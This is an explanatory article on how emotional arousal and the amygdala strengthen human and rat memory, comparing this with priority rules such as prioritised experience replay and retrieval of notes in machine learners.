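# Emotional arousal, the amygdala and memory strength, and what they suggest for prioritising learning in AI systems

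## What do emotional arousal, memory strength and priority mean?

Researchers who study emotional memory examine how a person's or animal's feelings around the time of an event affect what it later remembers. People tend to remember arousing events better than dull ones. Psychologists call this the emotional memory advantage, and it depends partly on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe. Engineers face a related problem when they build programs that learn from experience. Such a program usually collects more experience than it can process closely, so engineers must decide which experiences it should learn from most, revisit or keep. Some of their rules resemble what emotion seems to do in brains, and a few are designed to imitate it.

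A driver commutes along the same road every day. One morning a lorry pulls out and the driver stops a metre short of it. A year later the driver can still describe the lorry, but remembers nothing of the drive on the day before the near-miss. The memory of the near-miss may have lasted because the driver paid closer attention, because the body's stress response strengthened the memory over the following hours, because the driver told the story at dinner, or because no other morning resembled it.

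Most near-misses are not remembered as well as this one. Chapman and Underwood (2000), in *Forgetting near-accidents*, followed 80 drivers over a year and more than 7,000 journeys, comparing what they reported soon after driving with what they recalled later. After a delay of up to two weeks, the drivers no longer reported an estimated 80% of their near-accidents. They were least likely to forget the serious ones and the ones they admitted causing. Drivers probably felt more strongly about these, but seriousness and blame are not measures of emotion.

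### Arousal and valence

Emotional arousal is how activated or excited a person or animal is, regardless of whether the feeling is pleasant. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling or event is. The near-miss is high in arousal and negative in valence, a winning goal is high in arousal and positive in valence, and a long wait for a late train is very low in arousal and mildly negative in valence.

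Experimenters try to separate arousal from valence by choosing their materials. In *Negative Hits Hit Different*, viewers gave negative and positive pictures similar average arousal ratings (65 and 62, against 25 for neutral pictures) but very different valence ratings (20 and 76). If people remember the negative pictures in such a set better than the positive ones, arousal is unlikely to be the reason. If they remember both kinds better than the neutral ones, the reason could be arousal or anything else that emotional pictures share.

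Ratings like these are the easiest measure of arousal to collect, but they vary between people. Zhang and Jia (2026), in *The Effects of Individualized Arousal on Recognition Memory of Words*, asked 40 people to rate Chinese words from 1 to 9 for valence and arousal, then compared the averages with published norms. The valence scores correlated at 0.91 and the arousal scores at only 0.58, so a word's published arousal score is a less reliable guide to a new reader's response than its valence score. Participants rated the words after a memory test on them, so a word may have felt more arousing because it felt familiar. This can happen whenever ratings follow a memory test.

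Bodily measures don't depend on what people are willing or able to report. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands of the hand become active, and those glands are controlled by the sympathetic nervous system, the branch that readies the body for action. Sympathetic activity also widens the pupil. Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008), in *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*, showed 27 students 96 grey-scale pictures, with brightness matched across the pleasant, neutral and unpleasant sets because light affects pupil size far more than emotion does. From about two seconds after a picture appeared, pupils were wider for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, and skin conductance followed the same pattern. Heart rate slowed most for unpleasant pictures, by about 1.8 beats a minute, and by about half that for the other two kinds. In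 this experiment, then, pupil size and skin conductance tracked arousal, while heart rate partly reflected valence.

Individual trials are much noisier than these averages. In *Arousal Effects on Pupil Size, Heart Rate, and Skin Conductance*, Wang, Baird and colleagues (2018) recorded all three signals while people looked at emotional faces. The typical trial-by-trial correlation between pupil size and either of the other two was below 0.1. Only skin conductance predicted how arousing a person would rate a face, and the team had to discard almost half of the skin conductance trials because the readings ran off the scale. Faces are mild stimuli, and stronger ones might have produced better agreement. Still, a study that measures "arousal" using one bodily signal could have reached a different answer with another.

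Stress hormones are a slower measure of arousal. *The dynamic interplay between acute psychosocial stress, emotion and autobiographical memory* describes a fast release of adrenaline and noradrenaline, followed by a slower release of cortisol from the adrenal glands. Researchers can measure cortisol in saliva, and they often use the salivary enzyme alpha-amylase as a proxy for the fast release. In *Time course of the physiological stress response to an acute stressor*, the enzyme rose immediately after a stress test and had dropped to its lowest level ten minutes later, so a late sample would have missed the response. Even with good timing, 11 of the 33 participants showed no rise above ten per cent.

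Salience, a looser term, is how much an event stands out because of its intensity, novelty or relevance. A car alarm is salient even to people who feel nothing about it. Authors use the word for such different properties that it means little until they say how they measured it.

### Encoding, consolidation and retrieval

Arousal can affect a memory during encoding, consolidation or retrieval. Encoding is taking in the event as it happens. Consolidation covers the processes in the hours and days afterwards that make the memory last. Retrieval is bringing the memory to mind later.

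Stress can improve or impair memory depending on when it occurs. According to *The dynamic interplay between acute psychosocial stress, emotion and autobiographical memory*, stress soon after learning generally improves later memory, while stress during retrieval generally impairs it. Stress before learning gives mixed results, which may partly depend on the exact interval. *Learning and memory under stress* describes work in which stress directly before learning improved later recognition, while stress half an hour before impaired it. Experimenters can also use timing to separate effects on attention from effects on later stages of memory. A drug or stressor given only after learning cannot have changed what a person attended to during learning, so any effect on memory must come from a later stage.

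Two neighbouring brain structures, the amygdala and the hippocampus, recur in this research. The amygdala is an almond-shaped group of cell clusters in the inner part of the temporal lobe, one on each side of the head. Neuroscientists know it best for its role in fear and in learning which things signal threat or reward. The hippocampus is a longer, curved structure just behind it, and people who lose it on both sides have great difficulty forming new memories of events. *The power of negative and positive episodic memories* describes the role of the hippocampus as binding the details of an episode, such as the place and the people present, into one stable memory. According to the modulation account, the most influential view of how the two structures cooperate, the amygdala acts through its basolateral part, mainly during consolidation, to strengthen memories that the hippocampus and other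 regions store.

### What a stronger memory can mean

*Unexpected Events Resist Directed Forgetting* uses "memory strength" to mean the likelihood that a person will retain an event over time. This definition is sensible, but researchers cannot observe that likelihood directly. They infer it from tests that measure different things.

In free recall, participants produce whatever they can from a studied list or set of pictures, without hints. The usual score is the number or share of items they produce. In a recognition test they see studied items mixed with new ones and call each "old" or "new". A correct "old" is a hit, and an "old" to a new item is a false alarm. Hits alone are a poor score, since someone who answers "old" every time gets all of them. The sensitivity score *d′* ("d-prime") corrects for this:

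*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means that the person cannot tell old items from new. Suppose someone calls 75% of old neutral words "old", and 45% of new ones. Their *d′* is 0.67 − (−0.13), or 0.80. If the same person also recognises 75% of old negative words but wrongly accepts 55% of new ones, *d′* falls to 0.55. Their memory is worse for the negative words, even though they recognise the same proportion of old ones. They are also more ready to say "old", a tendency researchers call response bias.

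Zhang and Jia found roughly this pattern. Their participants studied 252 words and a day later judged whether each of these words, and each of 126 new ones, was old or new. Hit rates hardly differed between kinds of word, but people wrongly called 55% of new negative words old, compared with 45% of new neutral words, and *d′* was 0.62 for negative words and 0.83 for neutral ones. Participants also gave more confident "old" answers to words they personally rated as highly arousing. But a confident "old" is correct only if the word was studied, so this result isn't evidence of better memory.

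How fast a memory fades is separate from how strong it is at first. The standard picture of forgetting comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the 1880s memorised lists of nonsense syllables and tested himself after various delays. According to the summary in *Visual memory* (Woodman and Polyn, 2026), he lost about half of a list within an hour and about four fifths within two days, then very little more for weeks. Each time he restudied a list, he forgot it more slowly afterwards. If people recall 80% of arousing words and 60% of neutral ones after five minutes, then 60% and 40% a day later, they remember more of the arousing words at both times, but recall of both kinds has dropped by 20 percentage points. To show that arousing words are forgotten more slowly, a study needs to test memory after at least two delays and find a wider gap between the two kinds of words at the later one.

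Memory strength can also refer to what remembering feels like. On the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Talarico and Rubin (2003), in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, asked 54 students how they had heard the news and about an ordinary event from the preceding days. They asked again 1, 6 or 32 weeks later. Both memories lost consistent details and gained contradictory ones at about the same rate, but vividness and belief in the memory's accuracy declined only for the ordinary event. Students who had reported stronger bodily reactions at the start later believed more firmly in their memory of the news, but were no more consistent about it. Consistency is an indirect measure of accuracy because a person can repeat the same mistake, though at least one of two contradictory accounts must be wrong.

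In the laboratory, researchers can compare what people remember with what they actually saw. Sharot, Verfaellie and Yonelinas (2007), in *How Emotion Strengthens the Recollective Experience*, showed 35 people emotional and neutral photographs on two consecutive days and tested them five minutes after the second session, on pictures from both days. Participants judged each picture old or new and said whether they "remembered" seeing it, with some re-experience of the moment, or merely "knew" that they had. Emotion made no reliable difference to recognition accuracy, measured by *d′*. It did produce more "remember" answers and more high-confidence hits, and this advantage was larger after a day than after five minutes. Emotion can therefore increase the feeling of remembering after a delay without improving accuracy.

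Accuracy depends on which part of the event people are tested on. *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* reviews experiments in which emotion strengthened people's sense that they remembered an item's context but made them worse at matching the item to its actual context, apparently because the emotional item drew their eyes away from its surroundings. When the experimenters told people to look at the surroundings, emotion helped. The driver in the near-miss may remember the lorry very well and the street poorly.

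### What a machine learner is

Most of the machine learners in question are neural networks. A network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training consists of changing them. For each example a formula, the loss, scores how wrong the network's output is, and calculus gives the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. The training program steps the other way:

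*θ* ← *θ* − *α* *g*

where *θ* stands for the parameters, *g* for the gradient and *α* for the learning rate, which sets how large a step to take. Too small a rate makes learning slow. With too large a rate each new example can undo what earlier ones taught.

In reinforcement learning the program acts, and a number called the reward tells it how well things went. It learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. The prediction error is the difference between what it got and what it expected:

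*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

*V*(*s*) is the reward the program predicted from the situation *s* it was in, *r* is the reward it received, and *V*(*s′*) is the reward it predicts from the new situation *s′*. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a program learning to drive in a simulator predicts 10 points from a stretch of road, then crashes, loses 90 points and the run ends, the signed error *δ* is −100. An unexpected bonus of 110 points at the same spot would give +100. The unsigned error, which ignores the sign, is 100 in both cases.

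The sign corresponds only loosely to valence, and the size only loosely to arousal. A patient who dreads a scheduled operation is highly aroused by something fully expected, and a wrong total in a spreadsheet can be a large surprise but cause no arousal.

Many reinforcement learners also store past experiences in a replay buffer. Each experience typically consists of a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. The program trains on samples from this buffer as well as on whatever has just happened, a practice called experience replay. In uniform replay, every stored experience is equally likely to be drawn.

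### Four places where priority can act

Priority is a number that makes a machine more likely to learn from, replay, keep or retrieve one experience than another. These are separate operations, and a rule for setting priority that works for one may be useless for the others.

The most direct way to prioritise experience *i* is to multiply its update step by a weight *w*, leaving the store of experiences unchanged. A crash might then move the parameters five times as far as an uneventful minute.

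Replay frequency determines how often the program takes a learning step on an experience, without changing the size of each step. If experience *i* has priority *p*, the program draws it with probability *P*(*i*) = *p* divided by the sum of all priorities in the store. Prioritised experience replay, the best-known method of this kind, bases *p* on the size of the prediction error. At any given parameter values, drawing an experience five times as often has the same average effect as making its step five times as large. In practice the two differ because the parameters change between draws, so the fifth small step starts from better values than the first. Designers can also cancel the extra effect with an importance weight, which shrinks the steps for experiences the program draws more often than they naturally occur.

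Priority can also determine which experiences the program keeps. A buffer has a fixed size, and once it is full, the usual rule discards the oldest entry when a new one arrives. A priority rule might discard the least surprising entry instead. Discarding a useful experience is hard to repair, because the program can't replay what it has deleted.

Retrieval matters most for language-model agents, which are programs that use a model trained on text to plan and carry out tasks. An agent may keep thousands of written notes about past events, but only a few fit into the text the model reads before it acts. A priority score can help select them. The model's parameters need not change, and a note that never scores high enough has no influence even though it remains stored intact.

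Human memory has rough counterparts to all four, but they are hard to separate. When the driver tells the story of the lorry, that is both retrieval and a kind of replay, which may slow forgetting. But Woodman and Polyn describe experiments in which recalling one part of a scene made people forget other parts. More replay also does not guarantee a more accurate memory. The students in the September 2001 study rated their rehearsal of the news at 5.2 on a seven-point scale and of the ordinary event at 2.5, yet Talarico and Rubin found the two memories equally inconsistent. A psychologist who tests the driver a year later sees only the combined result, whereas an engineer can change the replay rule, hold the other three fixed and measure the difference.

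## How much better are arousing events remembered, and what is lost?

Psychologists usually express the size of the emotional memory advantage as a standardised difference, *d*:

*d* = (*M*ₑ − *M*ₙ) / *SD*

*M*ₑ is the average memory score for emotional items and *M*ₙ the average for neutral ones. *SD*, the standard deviation, measures how widely scores spread around their average. *d* can compare scores of any kind, including the sensitivity score *d′*, which is a different measure despite the similar symbol. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average emotional score is higher than about 69% of the neutral scores.

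### The size of the advantage

Free recall produces some of the largest differences. In *Neural correlates of emotional memory enhancement*, Amini, Coynel and colleagues (2026) showed 1,591 young adults 24 negative, 24 neutral and 24 positive pictures. Ten minutes later they gave a surprise test, in which participants wrote down every picture they could remember. On average, participants recalled 11.4 negative pictures and 7.2 neutral ones (*d* = 1.26). About four in five recalled both more negative and more positive pictures than neutral ones, so the effect was widespread.

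Meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies, give smaller figures. *Preferential Consolidation of Emotional Memory During Sleep* (Lipinska, Stuart and colleagues, 2019) combined 31 articles with 2,832 participants. The memory advantage of negative over neutral material was *d* = 0.52 when people slept between learning and test, and 0.58 when they stayed awake. For positive over neutral material, it was 0.22 with sleep and 0.12 without, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

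Much of the gap between these results and those of Amini and colleagues probably comes from the type of test. The figures comparing negative with neutral material came from recognition tests. In the few datasets that combined negative and positive material, *d* after sleep was 1.79 with free recall and 0.85 with recognition. Across 17 studies, Yin, Shanks and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of emotion on judgments of learning and memory*, found an advantage of 0.59 in free recall and almost none (0.01) in recognition. They scored old/new recognition by hit rate alone. Response bias is unlikely to have hidden an advantage, because a readiness to call emotional items "old" would have raised that score.

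Yin and colleagues also found signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished. When they corrected for this, their overall estimate fell from 0.38 to −0.08, with a plausible range from −0.78 to 0.09. Such corrections treat small studies with large effects as a sign of missing results, but a real difference between recall and recognition can produce the same pattern. Amini and colleagues' experiment had 1,591 people, far too many for chance to explain a *d* above 1. The advantage in free recall is therefore secure, while averages based on small recognition studies are probably too high.

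The figures above measure an advantage for emotional material, and arousal may be responsible for only part of it. Lipinska and colleagues sorted material by valence and left out a study that sorted it by arousal. In Amini and colleagues' study, positive pictures had a larger advantage over neutral ones (*d* = 1.49) than negative pictures did, even though published ratings put the positive pictures lower in arousal (4.9 against 5.9 on a nine-point scale). In the studies that Yin and colleagues pooled, the advantage was about the same whether experimenters had matched emotional and neutral items for arousal (0.44) or not (0.42), although few studies had matched them. Alaifan (2025), in *Valence influences on episodic memory*, argues that valence can account for the main findings that researchers usually attribute to arousal.

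### What happens as time passes

The idea that arousal matters more after a delay goes back to Kleinsmith and Kaplan's *Paired-Associate Learning as a Function of Arousal and Interpolated Interval* (1963). Participants learned words paired with digits while the experimenters recorded their skin conductance, then tried to recall the digits two minutes to a week later. Soon after learning, they did better on the pairs that had produced weak skin responses, but they forgot these pairs quickly and at long delays did better on the high-arousal pairs. In *Individual Differences and Arousal* (1990), Revelle and Loftus proposed that arousal hinders some part of short-term memory but helps memory over longer periods.

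The early disadvantage for arousing material did not replicate reliably. According to *The Implications of Arousal Effects for the Study of Affect and Memory*, Schmitt and Forrester found no such disadvantage in 1973 when they classified word pairs by skin conductance. Studies that used introversion or time of day as a stand-in for arousal also failed to find it. Other experimenters found that people remembered arousing words better at both the immediate and later tests. The more modest claim that people forget arousing material more slowly held up better.

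Sharot and Phelps (2004), in *How arousal modulates memory*, tested memory for arousing and neutral words while trying to hold attention constant. Participants looked at a word in the centre of a screen while an arousing or neutral word appeared briefly at the edge. Some took a recognition test on the edge words immediately, others 24 hours later. Recognition of neutral words got worse over the day, while recognition of arousing words stayed the same.

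Comparisons over longer delays give less clear results. In *Effect of Time Delay on Recognition Memory for Pictures*, Wang (2014) tested separate groups of about 20 students after five minutes, a day or a week. Accuracy was scored as *A′*, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect recognition. Between the day and the week, it fell from 0.97 to 0.92 for neutral pictures but only from 0.94 to 0.92 for negative ones, and Wang concluded that negative emotion slows forgetting for a time. From five minutes to a week, however, the drops were almost the same, at 0.05 for neutral pictures and 0.04 for negative ones. After a week, students recognised negative pictures no better than neutral ones, and positive pictures less well than both. Many students had perfect hit rates, so the test may have been too easy to show an advantage at the shorter delays.

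Alaifan's own meta-analysis and three large experiments are more favourable, supporting a larger memory advantage for arousing events after long intervals than after short ones. *Disentangling emotional source memory* (Ventura-Bort, Katsumi and colleagues, 2024) also cites several studies in which people recognised arousing items only slightly better than neutral ones after three to five minutes, but clearly better after a day or more.

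Arousal seems to strengthen memory through one process around the time of learning and a partly separate one later. Schümann and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of immediate and delayed effects of emotional arousal on episodic memory*, tested 690 people immediately and again after a delay. Participants remembered emotional pictures better at both tests, but the size of their immediate advantage was almost uncorrelated with how much it grew afterwards. If a single process, such as closer attention to arousing pictures, made memories both stronger at first and slower to fade, the people with the largest immediate advantage should also have gained most later.

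The near-zero correlation between the immediate advantage and the later gain probably understates their true relationship. The later gain is the delayed advantage minus the immediate one. If a lucky guess inflates someone's immediate advantage, it shrinks their apparent gain by the same amount, which pushes the correlation downwards. Testing 690 people makes the correlation precise but does not remove this bias. The result is good evidence against a single process that drives both effects strongly, but weaker evidence that the effects are independent.

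The early process need not involve consolidation. *Effects of Valence and Age on Facets of Episodic Memory* attributes the advantage at short delays mainly to features of the materials, such as closer links in meaning among emotional items. The advantage can also depend on whether a list mixes emotional and neutral items, and an arousing item can change memory for the items around it.

Sleep seemed a likely time for the later process, since the brain consolidates many kinds of memory then. If sleep favoured emotional memories, the gap between emotional and neutral items should be wider after a night's sleep than after a day awake. Lipinska and colleagues' main figures, 0.52 and 0.58, do not show this. In nine of their datasets, however, what people had learned before the delay was measured and subtracted from the later score. In these, the advantage for negative material was 0.64 after sleep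 and 0.18 after waking. Subtracting the starting level is the better way to study retention, but with only nine small datasets the margins of error are wide, and the two ranges overlap.

A second meta-analysis, *Sleep's impact on emotional recognition memory* (2020), also found no general benefit. In 22 comparisons between sleep and wake groups, both groups remembered emotional material better than neutral material by a similar margin, which suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on sleep. However, eight studies suggested a larger advantage after rapid-eye-movement sleep, when dreams are most vivid, than after deep slow-wave sleep. Cunningham, Stickgold and Kensinger (2022) warn in *Investigating the effects of sleep and sleep loss* that researchers may have overrated sleep's role because striking early results are easier to publish, but they don't rule out that sleep helps reliably under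 particular conditions.

### Peripheral details, source and context

A person who remembers an arousing object well may remember its surroundings poorly. In a typical experiment, people see either a crashed car or an intact one in front of the same street, then take separate memory tests on the cars and the streets. According to *Emotions in motion* (Castillo-Madrigal, Yoder and colleagues, 2026), people usually remember the central details of negative material better and the peripheral details worse, but most of the evidence comes from still pictures, whereas real events move and involve several senses. *Bridging EEG Oscillations and Autonomic Arousal in Emotional Memory Encoding* (Kafafi, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect is well documented in younger adults but less is known about how it changes towards middle age.

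The average advantage may also leave out part of this trade-off. In eight of the 36 datasets that Lipinska and colleagues pooled, the memory scores were for objects in the foreground of a picture. If people in those experiments forgot more of the background behind emotional objects, the pooled figure does not include that loss.

Source memory is a person's memory for where, when or how they came across something. In *Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on source memory*, Pereira, Teixeira-Santos and colleagues (2022) combined 53 studies with 3,040 participants and found that source memory was, on average, slightly worse for negative (*d* = −0.14) and positive (−0.11) stimuli than for neutral ones. But when they compared stimuli by arousal, source memory was better for high-arousal stimuli than for low-arousal ones (0.27), and better still for medium-arousal ones (0.49).

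These results can both be true, even though emotional stimuli tend to be more arousing than neutral ones, because they come from separate analyses and a low-arousal stimulus isn't necessarily neutral. A picture of a graveyard, for example, can be sad without being exciting. The small loss for emotional material therefore can't simply result from higher arousal. Pereira and colleagues also found that the results varied with experimental method.

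Ventura-Bort and colleagues designed their experiments to give emotion the best chance of improving memory. They pooled seven studies with 333 participants. Each participant saw an everyday object alone for three seconds, and then a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant scene appeared behind it for five more. In six of the studies, the researchers asked participants to imagine the object as part of the scene. A week later, participants saw the objects again, mixed with new ones. When they recognised an object, they tried to say which of the three kinds of scene had been behind it.

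Someone who answers "unpleasant" every time would get all the unpleasant scenes right, so the team used a score that penalises overused answers. For each kind of scene, it multiplies the share of those scenes that a person identifies by the share of their answers naming that kind that are correct. If someone identifies 60% of the neutral scenes, and half of their "neutral" answers are right, their score for neutral scenes is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30.

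Across all recognised objects, scores were 0.05 lower for pleasant scenes and 0.04 lower for unpleasant scenes than for neutral ones. Emotional scenes had an advantage only when participants said they "remembered" an object. For these answers, participants who had not undergone a stress test scored about 0.09 higher for pleasant scenes than for neutral ones, and about 0.04 higher for unpleasant scenes. When they said they merely "knew" they had seen the object, they did worse with emotional scenes.

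So emotion improved source memory in these studies only for a subset of answers, which participants selected themselves by saying "remember". Recalling an emotional scene may prompt a person to say "remember", in which case these answers would include many objects whose emotional background the person had recalled. The comparison over all recognised objects avoids this problem, and the small loss it shows agrees with the one Pereira and colleagues found.

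The design also differs from the usual source-memory experiment, in which the item is emotional and its source is a neutral detail, such as a colour or a position on the screen. Here the source was emotional, so a participant could answer correctly by recalling that the scene was horrible without recalling what was in it. The scenes' emotion had little effect on how well people recognised the neutral objects in front of them. People recognised objects from pleasant scenes slightly more often, but a statistical comparison favoured a model that left emotion out.

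Other experiments have found much larger gains for associations. *Affective Enhancement of Episodic Memory* compares negative with neutral trials in adults of all ages, and reports a *d* of only 0.18 for memory of individual items but 1.68 for associative memory (memory for what went with what). This result is inconsistent with a general rule that emotion weakens memory for context. Memory for context is most likely to suffer when the context is a neutral background that competes with an emotional object for attention. It may be unaffected, or improve, when the context is itself emotional or when people deliberately link it to the object.

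### Flashbulb memories

Flashbulb memories are vivid, lasting memories of learning shocking news. People often recall where they were, who told them and what they were doing, even though these details had nothing to do with the news. Rasmussen, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The days we never forget*, note that these memories are open to forgetting and distortion, but that people keep a strong sense of reliving them and remain highly confident in them.

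People can remain confident in a memory years after it has become inaccurate. The morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, Neisser and Harsch (*Phantom Flashbulbs*, 1992) asked students how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, they asked 44 of them again. Their second accounts averaged 2.95 on a scale from 0 to 7 for agreement with the first, and a quarter of the students scored zero. Their average confidence was 4.17 out of 5.

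Without a comparison event, we can't tell from those figures whether emotion made the memories worse than ordinary ones. Talarico and Rubin compared memories of the September 2001 attacks with memories of an everyday event and found that both lost consistency at about the same rate, which suggests that it did not. But other researchers who compared repeated accounts of negative and neutral events found the negative accounts more consistent, though both were only moderately so.

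People also overestimate how well they will remember emotional material. In the studies that Yin and colleagues pooled, participants saw each item and immediately predicted how likely they were to remember it. In studies that tested recognition, the predictions were much higher for emotional items than for neutral ones, with a standardised difference of 0.71, but the actual difference in recognition was 0.01. Some of the confidence in flashbulb memories may therefore come from a belief that emotional events are hard to forget, although remembering shocking news is very different from remembering pictures seen in a laboratory.

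Flashbulb studies examine memories of real and sometimes frightening events, but researchers have little control over what people do afterwards. Rasmussen and colleagues describe a study of people with Alzheimer's disease after the Kobe earthquake of 1995. Two months later, 86.3% remembered the earthquake and only 31.4% remembered having a brain scan, which was distinctive but less emotional. The earthquake was more arousing, but it also had lasting effects, filled the news and gave people something to talk about for weeks, and any of these could have helped them remember it.

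Rehearsal is especially hard to separate from emotion, because people talk most about the events that move them. Rasmussen and colleagues summarise an earlier comparison of five kinds of personal memory, in which people had shared their flashbulb memories more often than any other kind. Personal involvement also matters. Danes with ties to the wartime resistance remembered the occupation and liberation of Denmark more clearly and accurately than other Danes, but they may have felt more at the time, known more about what was happening or told the story more often since.

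Researchers studying real events can ask people how often they have told the story and adjust for the answer statistically, but someone who remembers the event vividly may overestimate the number. Researchers also rarely have a recording of what happened, so they usually have to measure whether a person's accounts are consistent instead of whether they are accurate. In the laboratory, researchers can choose the materials, keep an exact record and vary the delay before testing. But they cannot ethically frighten anyone as much as an earthquake does, so the size of the memory advantage for arousing pictures may be a poor guide to its size for such events.

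## How does the amygdala strengthen memories stored elsewhere in the brain?

It is hard to tell whether people's memories of an arousing event last because they paid closer attention to it, retold it or consolidated it more strongly. In rats, researchers can isolate consolidation by keeping the event the same and changing only what happens in the brain afterwards.

In the modulation account, arousal strengthens consolidation by releasing hormones and neurotransmitters that activate the basolateral amygdala. *Amygdala Modulation of Memory Consolidation* (McGaugh, McIntyre and Power, 2002) traces interest in the idea to 1964, when Goddard found that passing a current through rats' amygdalas just after an unpleasant training experience impaired their memory. Later experimenters found that weak stimulation after a weak shock improved memory. Disruption of a memory held in the amygdala could explain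 Goddard's result, but not this improvement.

### Giving the drug after training

Many of the experiments use a task called inhibitory avoidance. The experimenter places a rat in the bright half of a box with two compartments. Rats prefer the dark, so it soon crosses into the dark half, where the floor gives it a brief electric shock. The experimenter takes it out and immediately injects either a drug or salt water. A day or two later, the experimenter puts the rat back in the bright half and times how long it waits before crossing. A rat that crossed after 15 seconds the first time and now waits two minutes presumably remembers the shock.

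Both groups of rats go through the same training before the drug enters the body, so the drug can't have made the shock more painful or the rats more attentive to the box. It has normally worn off by the time of the test, so it can't directly affect the rats' behaviour then either.

A drug might still make rats timid for days, so that they hesitate regardless of what they remember. Atucha and Roozendaal (2015), in *The inhibitory avoidance discrimination task to investigate accuracy of memory*, ran a test that can detect this. They gave rats a footshock, then injected some of them under the skin with yohimbine, which stimulates the noradrenaline system, at 0.3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Forty-eight hours later, they timed how long the rats hesitated in the box where they had received the shock and in a modified box that was new to them. Yohimbine made the rats hesitate longer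 only in the first box, whereas general timidity would have made them hesitate longer in both.

*Contributions of the Nucleus Accumbens Shell in Mediating the Enhancement in Memory* describes an avoidance experiment in which noradrenaline infused into the basolateral amygdala improved rats' memory only if they received it immediately after training. This suggests that the improvement was not a lasting side effect of the drug, which would have appeared after a later infusion too.

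Another possibility is that the drug feels unpleasant and acts as a second punishment, which the rat then associates with the box. Barsegyan, McGaugh and Roozendaal (2014), in *Noradrenergic activation of the basolateral amygdala modulates the consolidation of object-in-context recognition*, used a task without any shock. Each rat spent three minutes with two identical objects in one box, then three minutes with a different pair in another box. The team immediately infused noradrenaline or saline into the basolateral amygdala through implanted tubes. A day later the rat returned to one of the boxes, which now held one object of each kind. It had seen both objects before, but only one of them in that box. Rats like novelty, so a rat that remembers which object belongs where should spend longer with the misplaced one:

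index = (*m* − *f*) / (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the time spent exploring the misplaced object and *f* the time spent on the other. Rats that got saline scored about zero, which means no memory, but rats that got 0.3 micrograms of noradrenaline clearly preferred the misplaced object. An unpleasant drug seems unlikely to create this preference, though it might make rats avoid the boxes or the objects. The result did not depend on which of the two boxes the rat had visited last before the infusion.

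### From the adrenal glands to the amygdala

During a frightening event, the adrenal glands release adrenaline into the blood. Little of it crosses into the brain, so it probably acts there indirectly. In the usual explanation, it activates receptors on the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs to the brainstem. The nerve excites cells in a brainstem relay, the nucleus of the solitary tract, and these excite the locus coeruleus. *Emotional enhancement of memory* (Tully and Bolshakov, 2010) describes the locus coeruleus as the brain's main source of noradrenaline, with fibres that reach the amygdala, the hippocampus and the cortex.

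Researchers can measure noradrenaline in a living rat by drawing fluid from its amygdala through a fine probe. McGaugh and two colleagues did this every 15 minutes around inhibitory avoidance training with a one-second shock of 0.55 milliamps. Noradrenaline rose after the shock and stayed high for longer than in earlier experiments that gave shocks without training. Rats that waited longer than the median when tested 24 hours later had released more noradrenaline in the hour after training than the other rats. This alone doesn't show that noradrenaline improved their memory, since a rat that felt more pain might release more noradrenaline and also learn more.

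The causal evidence comes from experiments that block the amygdala's influence. Propranolol is a beta-blocker, a drug that occupies some of the receptors noradrenaline acts on. McGaugh and colleagues describe experiments in which adrenaline given after training improved memory in ordinary rats but not in rats that also had propranolol in the amygdala. Lesions of the basolateral amygdala also removed the benefit, as did cutting the stria terminalis, a major bundle of fibres that connects the amygdala to other regions. Rats without a working basolateral amygdala can still learn and remember inhibitory avoidance, but the hormone no longer improves their memory, as one would expect if the amygdala modulates the memory but does not store it.

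The slower stress hormones are the glucocorticoids, mainly cortisol in people and corticosterone in rats. They lag behind adrenaline because, as *Molecular Mechanisms of Stress-Induced Increases in Fear Memory Consolidation within the Amygdala* explains, the hypothalamus must first signal the pituitary gland, which then signals the adrenals. Unlike adrenaline, glucocorticoids enter the brain easily and can bind to receptors in the amygdala itself, but they still depend on noradrenaline to improve memory. Roesler, Parent and colleagues (2021), in *Amygdala-hippocampal interactions in synaptic plasticity and memory formation*, report that a beta-blocker in the basolateral amygdala prevents drugs that mimic glucocorticoids from improving memory. Even when a glucocorticoid-like drug is put straight into the hippocampus, it improves avoidance memory only if the basolateral amygdala is working.

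Another neurotransmitter, acetylcholine, seems to act after noradrenaline. Drugs that block acetylcholine receptors in the amygdala prevent noradrenaline from improving memory, but drugs that mimic acetylcholine still improve memory when beta-blockers are given.

### Where the memories are stored

In 1994 Packard, Cahill and McGaugh trained rats in a water maze, a pool in which the animals must find a platform to climb onto. In the spatial version, rats use their surroundings to learn where the platform is, which requires the hippocampus. In the cued version, they learn to swim to a visible marker, which requires the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain that supports habits. After training, the researchers infused the stimulant amphetamine into one of three regions. It improved only spatial memory when infused into the hippocampus, only cued memory when infused into the caudate nucleus,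 and both when infused into the amygdala.

Just before the test, the team silenced brain regions with the anaesthetic lidocaine. Silencing the hippocampus removed the improvement in spatial memory, and silencing the caudate removed the improvement in cued memory. But rats that had received amphetamine in the amygdala still showed the improvement when the team silenced the amygdala. The amygdala must therefore have changed something outside itself after training, and the rats no longer needed the amygdala to benefit from that change.

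The cortex is also involved. Power, Thal and McGaugh damaged the cells that supply it with acetylcholine in some rats. After inhibitory avoidance training, each rat received 0, 0.3 or 1.0 micrograms of noradrenaline in the basolateral amygdala. Both doses made intact rats wait longer when tested later. The damaged rats remembered the shock about as well as intact rats that got no noradrenaline, but neither dose improved their memory.

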